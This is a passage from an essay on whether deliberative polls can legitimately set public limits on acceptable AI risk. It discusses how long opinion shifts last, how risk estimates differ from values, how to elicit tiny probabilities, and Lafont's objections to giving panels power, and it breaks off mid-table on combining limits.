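The best-known evidence on whether opinions last comes from America in One Room. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend in Dallas. They combined the 26 questions that most divided the parties into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
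|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Two-thirds of the overall shift had disappeared. The large shifts on immigration and foreign policy had mostly reversed, while the small one on health remained almost intact. When Fishkin and colleagues accounted for the control group, the remaining effects appeared to "wash out".

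The weekend seems to have had a longer-lasting effect on how people voted. In October 2020, a year after Dallas, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, especially among people with moderate policy views and no college degree. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) adds that participants who had known little or cared little about politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

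The voting result doesn't show that opinions on policy last. The researchers last asked the policy questions in July and did not repeat them in October. A participant could follow the news more closely and vote for a different candidate while going back to her old view on refugees. A regulator setting a risk limit would rely on participants' opinions about the limit, which are the kind that faded.

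Fishkin and colleagues don't think a deliberative poll is undermined when the opinion changes fade. Its purpose is to learn what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with competing arguments. Afterwards, participants forget some of what they learned and return to their usual friends and news sources, so some reversal is to be expected.

This is a good defence if people went back to their old opinions because they forgot the arguments. But some of the original shift may have come from wanting to fit in with the group, and that influence would also fade once everyone went home. Repeating the knowledge questions in the follow-up would help organisers tell which happened. If participants still remembered the facts but had returned to their old opinions, forgetting them couldn't explain the reversal.

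Opinions about AI risk might fade more slowly than opinions on immigration, which was a major subject of an election campaign. In the Michigan trial on dementia research, the effect on willingness to join the gene-transfer study lasted at least a month, but that is a much shorter follow-up than ten months.

### How quickly opinions about AI go out of date

An opinion can also go out of date without fading. A participant may remember everything she learned about AI agents, but if the agents have since become much more reliable or dangerous, her opinion may no longer fit the facts.

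The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said the 2025 forum on agents was meant to provide "durable steers in this rapidly evolving space". But participants were cautious about medical and financial tasks, presumably in part because of how well agents performed them at the time. Publication also takes time. Meta held its first forum on chatbots in October 2023, and Chang and colleagues published their analysis the following April. The law can change just as quickly. Colorado replaced its AI act seven months after Stanford's poll on it.

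In the American forums, the share of participants who saw AI as positive before deliberating fell by almost half a percentage point per month between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a result could be off by about three points after six months. This is only a crude average, because the samples and topics differed and opinion may change suddenly after an accident or a new release.

A panel's judgment of how much risk is acceptable should last longer than its opinion about a particular product. Suppose a panel accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people, and experts estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000. A new model then leads the experts to raise their estimate to 1 in 5,000. The panel's limit still applies, and the regulator can conclude that the risk is now too high. If the panel had instead voted to allow the most advanced models with certain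 safeguards, its vote would have rested on the old estimate, and the regulator would have to ask again.

The limit would still need updating if the benefits changed. In the simple model, a panel that set its limit when AI mostly saved office workers time might accept twice the risk if AI became twice as valuable. A regulator could therefore decide in advance what would trigger a new poll, such as a major medical advance, a serious accident or a type of harm that the briefing hadn't covered.

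It could also put the same question to a new sample every year, but small changes would be hard to interpret. If each poll has a margin of error of 5.3 points, two results must differ by about 7.5 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation, and by more if the briefings or experts have changed.

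## What would a post-deliberation opinion be evidence of?

Suppose a regulator asks two separate panels whether a company should release a powerful AI model, and about two-thirds of each panel support the release after deliberating. Agreement between the panels makes a fluke less likely, but the regulator still has to work out whether the result is evidence of how dangerous the model is, what people value, what they would consent to, or what is morally acceptable. A deliberative poll could be good evidence of one of these and almost no evidence of another.

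### Two people who change their minds

Ana and Ben, the commuters from the motorcycle example, take part in the poll. The harm is now a serious accident within a year of the release.

| Participant | Believes the risk is | Would accept at most | Supports release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before | 1% | 0.1% | No |
| Ana, after | 0.01% | 0.1% | Yes |
| Ben, before | 1% | 0.1% | No |
| Ben, after | 1% | 2% | Yes |

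Ana lowered her risk estimate after hearing an engineer explain the safeguards, but the level of risk she would accept hasn't changed. Ben still thinks the model is as dangerous as he did on Friday, but after a doctor told his group what it could do for patients, he would now accept 20 times as much risk. A survey that measures only support for the release would show the same shift for both.

If engineers later find that the risk is 0.5%, and both participants believe them, Ana will turn against the release and Ben won't. A regulator who knows only that both supported it can't predict this or work out a risk threshold from their support, since Ana's limit is 0.1% and Ben's is 2%. The Norwegian poll on AI in public services has the same problem, because its participants' opinions may have changed the way Ana's did or the way Ben's did.

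### How large the risk is

Participants' risk estimates mostly reflect what the speakers told them. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Soares also took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from around 50% to around 70%.

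This was not a deliberative poll, because the audience chose to come, there was no control group, and only one speaker made the case. But the pattern of changes would be a concern in a deliberative poll too. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. In 2023, other researchers asked AI specialists a similar question, without the condition about unimpeded companies, and the median answer was 5%. If one of those specialists had given the talk, the people who had known a little might well have left less worried than they came.

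The newcomers had little information about AI that the speakers didn't also have, so a regulator who averaged the newcomers' estimates with experts' estimates would be counting some experts' views twice. Participants can add something when they know a relevant fact at first hand. A nurse, for instance, may know that nobody on a busy ward will double-check an AI system's dosage advice. The regulator should pass that fact to the people estimating the risk, and it is just as useful if only one participant mentions it.

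Experts have to supply the estimate, but their figures are rough too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that the probabilities in risk management come from experts' qualitative judgements and are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when a decision can't wait.

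Very small estimates need a further correction. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that it would be naive to adopt that figure, because the report's argument may be flawed. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

In the paper's example, a solid-looking argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were also 1 in 1,000 (my illustrative figure), the risk from that possibility alone would be one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. A random sample of citizens can't estimate these probabilities any better than it can estimate the report's original figure. It can help decide how cautious to be about them, which Koessler and colleagues class as a value judgement.

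### What people value

Engineers can estimate how likely an accident is, but they aren't trained to judge how many years sooner cancer treatments would have to arrive to make up for that risk. On this question, participants know something experts don't, namely what they themselves care about. Luskin and colleagues expect serious discussion to help people see which policies serve their values and interests, and sometimes to help them understand those values better.

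People often express values about risk as fear or anger. Roeser argues in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* that emotions about risk can draw attention to morally important features that we would otherwise miss. Somebody horrified by a risk from AI may have noticed that the people in danger never agreed to it and will get none of the profits. Officials may be tempted to treat such emotions as mistakes, even though a count of expected deaths leaves both of these facts out.

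Horror can also come from a false belief, such as the idea that a chatbot already controls nuclear weapons. Organisers can check for this by correcting the belief and asking again. If the person is just as horrified, the false belief probably wasn't the reason.

The strongest case for using post-deliberation opinion is as evidence of people's values. Experts still need to describe what would probably happen under each option, including who would gain and who would suffer. After that, a machine learning specialist is no better placed than a bus driver to say which trade-off is worth making. The poll shows how values vary across the sample, though a regulator who wants a single number still has to combine different people's limits on acceptable risk.

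### What people would consent to

Koessler and colleagues mention consent by the affected individuals as a possible test of acceptable risk, alongside numerical limits. Poll participants can't give this consent for everyone else, although a poll seems well suited to the test because participants learn about a risk and then say whether they would accept it. Similarly, a surgeon can't operate on a patient just because 90% of similar patients, fully informed, said they would agree to the operation. The survey gives the surgeon a good reason to ask this patient, who may say no.

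Post-deliberation support likewise predicts how an informed public would respond. At most, it amounts to consent by the participants who voted in favor. Everyone else would face the risk without having agreed to it. This problem is harder to solve for AI than for surgery because an individual usually can't opt out of the risk. If a model could help someone release a virus, people who refuse to use the model would be in as much danger as those who use it.

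The poll also has to include the people exposed to the risk. Residents of Gyeongju accepted more nuclear waste storage in a process that left out neighbouring Ulsan. A poll of Americans would leave out most of the people an American AI model could harm, and would be very weak evidence of what Nigerians or Indians would agree to.

Even among participants, "would you accept this risk?" and "should the government allow it?" are different questions. Someone might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk in return for a better medicine but think it wrong to impose the same risk on their neighbours.

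### What is morally acceptable

Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that public acceptance can't capture everything that matters morally about a technology, particularly when the risks cross borders or fall on later generations. For example, a panel could unanimously accept a risk that would harm only people born after the participants had died. Taebi wants policymakers to examine both acceptance and ethics.

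*Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* looks at three projects that turned wastewater into drinking water, and concludes that even an ideal public participation strategy would not ensure that such a project is ethically acceptable.

Some risk limits reflect moral considerations that a survey of the general public could miss. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Most adults aren't in any of these places, so a survey about the risks they would accept for themselves would do little to justify the stricter limits. The argument for those limits has to start from what society owes to people who can't protect themselves or leave.

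Considered opinion still has a role in moral argument. Taebi proposes using wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and background theories, and revise any of them until they fit together. A panel could supply the judgements about cases. If a principle implies that a certain risk is acceptable, but nearly everyone on the panel still finds the risk outrageous after hearing the best case for it, philosophers have a reason to re-examine the principle. They might find a flaw in it or find that the panel overlooked somebody's interests, but they can't tell which from the size of the majority.

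### The shift and the final opinion

Suppose two panels both end the weekend with a median limit of 1 in 100,000, but the first began at 1 in 1,000 and the second began at 1 in 100,000. If their discussions were equally good, a regulator has as much reason to rely on the second panel's limit as on the first's, because a person can weigh every argument and still conclude that her initial opinion was right. Most participants in the Korean reactor poll kept their initial opinion.

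Luskin and colleagues define an attitude as a position on a scale, separate from the beliefs behind it. Two people can hold the same position even if one has more accurate or balanced beliefs. A person can also hold the same position for poor reasons on Friday and good ones on Sunday, in which case her shift will be zero.

A shift larger than the control group's shows that the baseline opinion was unstable, which is useful for judging ordinary surveys. About half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits. If a deliberative poll with the same question moved the median limit on acceptable risk a hundredfold, regulators should be wary of the original figure. If the limit hardly moved, they could probably rely on much cheaper surveys.

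A group's average opinion can change little even when its members' opinions change a lot. In the 21 deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed, a group's average moved by 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the individuals in it moved by an average of 0.203. More than half of the individual movement therefore cancelled out within groups, although some of that movement probably came from careless answering.

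A participant whose opinion didn't change may also have been stubborn or bored. Organisers could check for this by asking everyone, at the end, to state the best argument against their own view. Someone who can do this well has probably considered the other side.

### The errors in a final opinion

The full-consideration attitude gives a standard for judging the final opinion. For any participant,

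final opinion = full-consideration attitude + information error + group error + organiser error.

The information error comes from facts she misunderstood or never learned. The group error comes from pressure to conform, or from arguments that happened to come up in her group but not in others. The organiser error comes from the questions, options, briefing, experts and moderators. Her baseline opinion also equals the full-consideration attitude plus an error from things like ignorance, inattention and one-sided news. Deliberation brings her closer to that attitude if the sum of the three final errors is smaller, in absolute value, than her baseline error.

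Suppose Carla's full-consideration attitude to a licensing rule would be 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she arrives at 3.

| | Fair briefing | Slanted briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Information error | −1 | −1 |
| Group error | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Organiser error | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Final opinion | 7 | 10 |
| Shift from baseline | +4 | +7 |
| Distance from full-consideration attitude | 1 | 4 |

The fair briefing reduces the distance from 3 to 1, while the slanted one increases it to 4 and produces a shift almost twice as large.

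Nobody can fill in this table for a real participant, but Luskin and colleagues expect deliberation to help when groups are more varied and have plenty of balanced, accurate information. Under those conditions, people find it harder to ignore or misread a good argument. Deliberation should also help more when the baseline error is large, as it probably is on a question few people have considered.

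Fewer kinds of factual errors can affect the level of risk a participant finds acceptable than can affect her opinion about releasing a product. If the question states the probability of harm, a mistaken belief about the actual probability shouldn't affect the limit she sets. She can still be wrong about how bad the harm would be or how much she would gain.

### Is there an opinion to find?

The equation assumes that people have a full-consideration attitude even if nobody can observe it. A rival view is that people construct their preferences while answering. On this view, someone who has never thought about how much catastrophic risk she would accept constructs a number from cues such as the options on the form, the comparison with flying or the last figure anyone mentioned. A different procedure would produce a different number, and neither would be a distorted version of her true limit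 because she doesn't have one.

Revel and Pénigaud hold a version of this view. They argue that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences, and that a collective will does not exist apart from the procedures that represent it.

The construction view is more plausible for some probabilities than for others. Hardly anyone would accept a 1 in 2 chance of a thousand deaths for a slightly better chatbot, and most people would accept a 1 in a trillion chance, regardless of who wrote the briefing. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, a person's values may not determine her answer. Her full-consideration attitude would then be a range, and the procedure would determine where in that range her answer fell.

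Revel and Pénigaud think a reasonable representation of what people want responds to real changes in preferences and can be mistaken, so they don't conclude that the results of such procedures are arbitrary. They compare such a representation to a compass, which shows a direction without prescribing a route, and warn against using it to make binding decisions.

Which view is right affects what a regulator should do when fair polls disagree. Suppose one poll produces a limit of 1 in 10,000 and another produces 1 in 100,000. If people have full-consideration attitudes, at least one poll contains an error, and it makes sense to look for that error. If people construct their limits, there may be no error to find. The regulator would then have to choose a number in that range and defend it with its own reasons, instead of presenting it as what the public really wants.

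### How much should one poll change a regulator's mind?

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the public would accept a particular risk after full consideration, and initially thinks the chances are even. Assume that a deliberative poll finds majority acceptance with probability 0.8 if the public would accept the risk after full consideration, and with probability 0.3 if it would not, because of misleading briefings, group pressure or bad luck.

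Picture 200 such questions. On 100 of them the considered public would accept the risk, and polls find acceptance on 80 of these. On the other 100 it would not, and polls find acceptance on 30. So when a poll finds acceptance, it is right 80 times out of 110:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

The regulator's confidence should rise from 50% to 73%, which still leaves a 27% chance that the public would say no after deliberation.

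A second poll helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. It would confirm 64 of the 80 correct findings and 9 of the 30 mistaken ones. When both polls find acceptance, that finding is therefore correct in 64 of 73 cases, or 88%.

If the second poll shares every error of the first, including the slant in the briefing, it will find acceptance in all 110 cases, 30 of them mistakenly, and the regulator's confidence should stay at 73%. Real repeat polls fall between this case and full independence. If the second poll copied the first one's result half the time and was independent otherwise, a second finding of acceptance would raise confidence to 79%.

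| Evidence | Confidence that the considered public would accept |
|---|---|
| Before any poll | 50% |
| One poll finds acceptance | 73% |
| Second poll, same errors | 73% |
| Second poll, half independent | 79% |
| Second poll, fully independent | 88% |

The answer also depends on the regulator's initial estimate. A regulator who had put the chance at only 10%, perhaps because earlier surveys found strong opposition, should raise it to 23% after one favourable poll.

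The 0.3 chance of mistaken acceptance matters at least as much as the 0.8. If the organisers left out the option of keeping the model off the market, and this doubled that chance to 0.6, a poll that found acceptance should raise the regulator's confidence only from 50% to 57%, even with an equally good sample and discussions.

These probabilities are invented. Organisers can't measure the real ones directly because they can't observe what the whole public would think after deliberating, but they could estimate them roughly from how often independently designed polls on the same question agree. Someone who thinks people construct their preferences during deliberation can use the same arithmetic by changing the hypothesis to "most fair procedures would end in acceptance".

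### How to ask for a limit

A questionnaire about acceptable risk should state the probability of harm, the benefit and who could be harmed, so that people don't have to rely on their own beliefs about them. One question might read: "Suppose a company's new AI model would help hospitals save 100 more lives a year in this country. It would also create a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, who could be anyone in the country. Should the government let the company release it?"

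Someone who says yes would next see a higher probability, and someone who says no would see a lower one, until the answers narrow down the person's limit. For example, someone who accepts 1 in 100,000 but refuses 1 in 10,000 has a limit between the two. Organisers should choose each person's starting probability at random so that they can check whether it influenced the limit.

Further questions would change one feature at a time. The victims might be users who chose the product, or people in another country who get no benefit from it. The number of deaths should also vary. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe limits the yearly probability of an accident to 10⁻⁵ for 10 deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Participants who share this aversion to large accidents would set limits that follow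 the same pattern. Those who weigh every death equally would make their limit only ten times stricter, and those who give the same limit for 100 deaths as for 1,000 may not have taken in the numbers.

Participants should also have a chance to see what their limit implies. In the example, someone who counts all lives equally would accept a risk of up to 1 in 10, because at that level attacks would kill an average of 100 people a year, the same number as are saved. Someone who stops at 1 in 10,000 gives a death in the attack 1,000 times the weight of a life saved in hospital. She may have good reasons, such as fearing that an attack of that size would lead to war, or she may not have noticed and may want to change her answer. Organisers could show this calculation to a random half of the groups to measure how much it affects the result.

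Organisers could ask separately what participants believe the real risk is and whether they accept it. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) reports a survey on using generative AI to resolve legal disputes. Respondents rated how severe the risks in a scenario were, how widely they would be felt and how plausible the scenario was. They separately rated their acceptance of the risk and explained the trade-off in their own words. By asking such questions before and after deliberation, organisers could tell Ana's kind of change from Ben's.

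Participants may not accept the stated probability. A man who distrusts AI companies might read "1 in 100,000", assume that the truth is closer to 1 in 100, and reject the risk. *Probing the Improbable* supports his doubt about such a low estimate. But his answer then shows that he rejects a risk of about 1 in 100, so organisers should ask him afterwards what probability he had in mind.

### Can people answer such a question?

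People's estimates of tiny probabilities can change greatly depending on how the question is asked. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. The institute later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. The format and the examples changed together, so either could be responsible. Both questions asked how large the risk was, but answers about how much risk is acceptable could easily have the same problem.

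Economists face a related difficulty when they ask people how much they would pay for safety. If people understand the numbers, they should be willing to pay about twice as much for twice the reduction in a small risk, but often they aren't. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, a Swedish survey about the value of health improvements, found that people were not willing to pay more for a larger expected improvement. One possible reason it gives is that small changes in probability are hard to communicate.

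Pictures seem to help. A paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999) describes a telephone survey in which Americans said what they would pay for a side-impact air bag. For some people, the air bag cut the yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000. For others it cut the risk from 2 to 1.5 in 10,000, half as large a reduction. The researchers had posted each person one of three visual aids, or none:

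- a ladder of risks on a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the risk by the same amount
- a similar ladder on a linear scale
- a sheet printed with 25,000 dots.

*Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) reports the final results. Without a visual aid, the amounts people would pay did not vary with the size of the risk reduction. With each of the three aids, they did, and with the logarithmic ladder or the dots, the amounts were consistent with the proportions that economic theory predicts. In an earlier study, Hammitt and Graham told people that a risk of 20 in 100,000 is like 105 minutes in a year, but this verbal comparison did not make their answers more sensitive to the size of the risk.

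A limit for AI might be a hundred times smaller than the risks in the air bag survey. To show 1 in a million with dots, organisers would need 40 of the sheets, with only one dot marked across all of them. In a road-safety question the dots can stand for drivers, but here they would have to stand for possible years, because the question is whether one large attack happens in a given year. The logarithmic ladder is easier to adapt because it needs only a few more rungs to reach 1 in a billion.

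Weather forecasting gives some grounds for optimism. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews experiments in which ordinary people understood probabilities and used them to make better decisions. People made few errors when researchers told them the probability that the wind would exceed 20 knots. But people hear weather forecasts every day and soon find out whether it rained, and nobody gets that kind of practice with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe.

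Advice on how to present probabilities conflicts to some extent. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, but one of the weather experiments found that people understood probabilities better than frequencies. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* also warns against comparing figures in the form "1 in X", because some readers think that 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. People could make the same mistake when a question moves them from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Organisers could avoid this by keeping the second number the same, as in 1,000 in 10 million and 100 in 10 million.

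They could also randomly assign participants to see the same risk in different forms, such as 0.001%, 10 in a million or a mark on a risk ladder. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, a survey on pandemic restrictions, used a similar split to test whether people notice the size of a risk. Respondents weighed stated levels of deaths, infection risk and lost income, and a random part of the sample saw a top infection risk of 35% instead of 25%. In an AI poll, participants should set the same limits whichever form they see, but answer differently when the risk itself differs.

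One advantage of a deliberative poll over all these surveys is that participants have more time. The air bag interviews took 20 to 25 minutes. Over a weekend, participants could practise with familiar risks, compare formats, ask a statistician to explain the numbers and correct answers they hadn't intended. They would answer the baseline survey without this practice, so some of the shift might come from learning to use the scale. This is another reason to rely on the final answers rather than the shift.

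Organisers could decide in advance which results would show that the poll had failed to measure an acceptable risk level. One might be that the median limits from two equivalent formats still differ by more than a factor of ten at the end of the weekend. Another might be that most participants would accept the same probability of 1,000 deaths as of 100 and can't give a reason.

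## Could a few hundred people legitimately set a risk limit for everyone?

Suppose 500 Americans take part in a well-run deliberative poll, and their median limit on the annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 100,000. A regulator would then know roughly what an informed public would accept. It would still need a reason to impose that limit on about 340 million people who did not take part, many of whom would prefer a different one.

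### Fishkin's case for listening to the sample

Fishkin argues that without deliberative polls, governments must either follow ordinary polls or ignore public opinion. Ordinary polls also leave out nearly the whole population, so he sees no reason to give an uninformed sample more say than an informed one. He asks which vote should decide the verdict if a jury voted once before the trial and once after it.

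In one of Fishkin's examples, a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for replacing the pay-as-you-go state pension with individual investment accounts fell from 69% to 29%. He attributes the drop to participants realising that they would carry the investment risk themselves. He argues that people who weren't there can judge that reason for themselves, so they wouldn't be following the panel blindly.

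The comparison with juries gives only limited support for letting a panel set a risk limit. Jurors decide whether the evidence against one defendant meets a standard of proof that judges and legislators have set, whereas the panel would be setting the standard itself. People who lose out from a deliberative poll also have no remedy similar to a convicted defendant's right to appeal.

### Lafont's objection

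Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that giving such a panel the power to decide would make a political system less democratic. Lafont (2017) observes in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that supporters want the panel to be both a filter that improves opinions and a mirror that reflects the public. If the panel deserves power because its opinions are better, experts or a panel that excluded biased citizens might deserve it more. Supporters could instead argue that the panel deserves power because it resembles the public, but it resembles the public less as deliberation changes its members' minds. Lafont says that participants who still claimed to speak for the people would be "usurpers".

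The comparison with experts is less damaging for acceptable risk than for most policy questions, because experts have no special knowledge of what other people value. It is a problem, though, that participants become less like the public as they deliberate, because people outside the event still hold their old opinions.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls deference "blind" when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made with the relevant information. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can still avoid blind deference, for example by following an organisation that shares her values. But a representative panel contains people with opposing values who have all heard the same arguments. Lafont argues that an outsider therefore has no more reason to think she would have joined the majority than the minority.

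That seems too strong. If 70% of a representative panel accept a limit, an outsider who knows nothing about how her values compare with other people's has about a 70% chance of ending up on the majority's side. Lafont herself accepts that people aren't deferring blindly if they defer to majorities because majority rule will most often give them what they want.

But most people know something about their own values. A woman who has always been more cautious than her neighbours can expect to disagree with the majority's limit in this poll and the next. Organisers could help her by publishing separate results for participants who arrived with values like hers. But if only 50 of the 500 participants were in that group, its margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

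The panel also doesn't answer to anyone. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, point out that politicians who ignore the voters can lose the next election, while randomly selected people have no mandate and never face an election. *Interpretative Interactions* disagrees, arguing that mini-publics can be authorised and held accountable in ways other than elections. If the panel's risk limit turned out to be too loose and an attack killed 1,000 people, voters could not remove anyone who had chosen the limit, though they could remove the politicians who had let the panel choose it.

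Unelected officials set existing risk limits, except in AI, where companies mostly set their own. Those officials answer to ministers, legislators and courts, so a panel with binding power would be less accountable than a regulator. It would arguably be more representative than a company board.

### Can a panel advise without deciding?

Lafont accepts panels that inform a wider debate and describes several uses for them. If most of the public would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 risk but a panel favors a limit of 1 in 100,000 after deliberating, campaigners for a stricter limit can tell their fellow citizens that people like them changed their minds. If the panel and the public agree but policy differs, officials can no longer dismiss the public's demand as uninformed. And if the public has no opinion, a panel can draw attention to what is at stake. Lafont's examples are gene editing and trade agreements,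 but numerical limits on AI risk would fit just as well.

Fishkin replies that advice already carries some power when elected authorities adopt it. In Mongolia, a deliberative poll produced recommendations on amending the constitution, and parliament later adopted some of them. Lafont answers that she opposes only power that bypasses the citizenry. Both also support Deliberation Day, a proposal by Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman to pay every citizen to spend a national holiday deliberating in local gatherings of about 500. If nearly everyone took part, nobody would have to defer to a sample. They therefore disagree mainly about what to do until then.

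Officials can ignore advice. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied public consultations on AI in three countries. Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, and policymakers did not appear to respond to them. A representative sample would be harder to dismiss than a few hundred volunteers, but officials could still dismiss it, and the public may not notice. Lafont and Urbinati think people have largely ignored citizens' assemblies because the assemblies gave the public nothing to do. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, raise the possibility that a government could damage its legitimacy by convening a mini-public and then not following its recommendations.

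An advisory panel can also have more influence than its name suggests. South Korea's president promised in advance to follow the panel on nuclear reactors. Lafont imagines a referendum in which voters with no opinion copy a panel's recommendation, raising support for the policy from 65% to 80% and making it look more popular than it is. A regulator could adopt a panel's limit because it was convenient, then blame the panel if people complained. Calling the panel advisory answers Lafont's objection only if officials have to defend the limit with their own reasons.

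### Why not leave the limit to experts?

Regulators might not need a panel if they could infer acceptable risk from what people already do. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried this in 1969 by comparing the death rates of activities with their benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He also counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station, which could serve as a benchmark for nuclear plants. Starr said he was describing the historical balance between risks and benefits, not recommending it as a standard.

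Most people who used the electricity had never heard the figure of four deaths and had no safer supplier to switch to, so they hadn't accepted those deaths in any meaningful sense. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen examined whether Starr's equations were valid and noted that surveys are another way to find out what risks society will accept.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies. How much people dreaded a hazard, and how new and poorly understood it was, explained much of what they considered risky. Dread was highest for hazards that seemed catastrophic and fatal. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of risks had hardly changed,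 but dread had become more influential, and lack of choice and control now contributed more to dread.

Participants also said how much safer each activity would have to be, or how much riskier it could become, to reach an acceptable level of risk. One group rated risks beforehand and the other rated benefits, so the last column gives both groups' averages.

| Activity | Perceived risk (least risky = 10) | Change needed to reach the acceptable level |
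|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.0 to 1.1 times safer |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 to 2.7 times safer |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.7 to 7.9 times safer |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | could be about 1.3 to 1.4 times riskier |
| Skiing | 29 | 7.1 to 12.1 times safer |

People saw nuclear power as riskier than cars but demanded a smaller improvement in its safety, so a frightening technology doesn't automatically get the strictest limit. Some of the answers are hard to take at face value. People wanted skiing to become at least seven times safer and handguns hardly safer at all, though the handgun average may combine opposite preferences. Participants also agreed much less about the changes they wanted (0.21 to 0.28, where 1 means identical rankings) than about the benefits (0.50).

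Slovic argues that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts' count of expected deaths. Ordinary people care whether a hazard could kill thousands at once, whether the victims had a choice, and whether the people who profit are also in danger. He regards these as legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually leave out.

Sunstein attributes more of the disagreement to error. People overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to probability once a hazard frightens them, and forget the benefits they would lose. In one of Slovic and Fischhoff's own studies, people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, though disease killed many times more. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue in *Risk Within Reason* that society often gives too much weight to improbable but vivid dangers and to the uncertain risks of frontier technologies, and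 too little to cars and diet. They add that people tend to demand extravagant safety when somebody else pays for it. A panel on AI could easily do this, because its members wouldn't pay for the safeguards directly.

The most contested case is a disaster that kills many people at once. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, questions whether it is irrational to be especially averse to such disasters, and considers fairness and citizens' choices alongside economic efficiency. Losing 1,000 people in one town can also destroy its schools and businesses, which would not happen if the deaths were spread across a country. Someone can therefore be more averse to the concentrated loss without misunderstanding the probabilities.

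Deliberation gives regulators evidence about hazards too new for Starr's method, although people can accept a risk more easily in a questionnaire than in real life. It also helps separate the legitimate concerns Slovic describes from the errors Sunstein describes, because participants can learn the death rates and the cost of safety before answering. If they still want a stricter limit for involuntary risks, ignorance of the figures is unlikely to be the reason. But a vivid story can also spread through a small group during discussion, so some of the errors may persist or get worse.

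### Whose limit counts?

In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk. Even if every participant has a clear and well-informed limit, a regulator still has to combine those limits into one.

Suppose five people state the highest yearly probability they would accept of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Their limits are 0, 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The mean is

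(0 + 0.000001 + 0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.01) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.002.

| Rule | Resulting limit | People who would accept it | Average deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 1 in 500 | 1 of 5 | 2 |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 3 of 5 | 0.01 |
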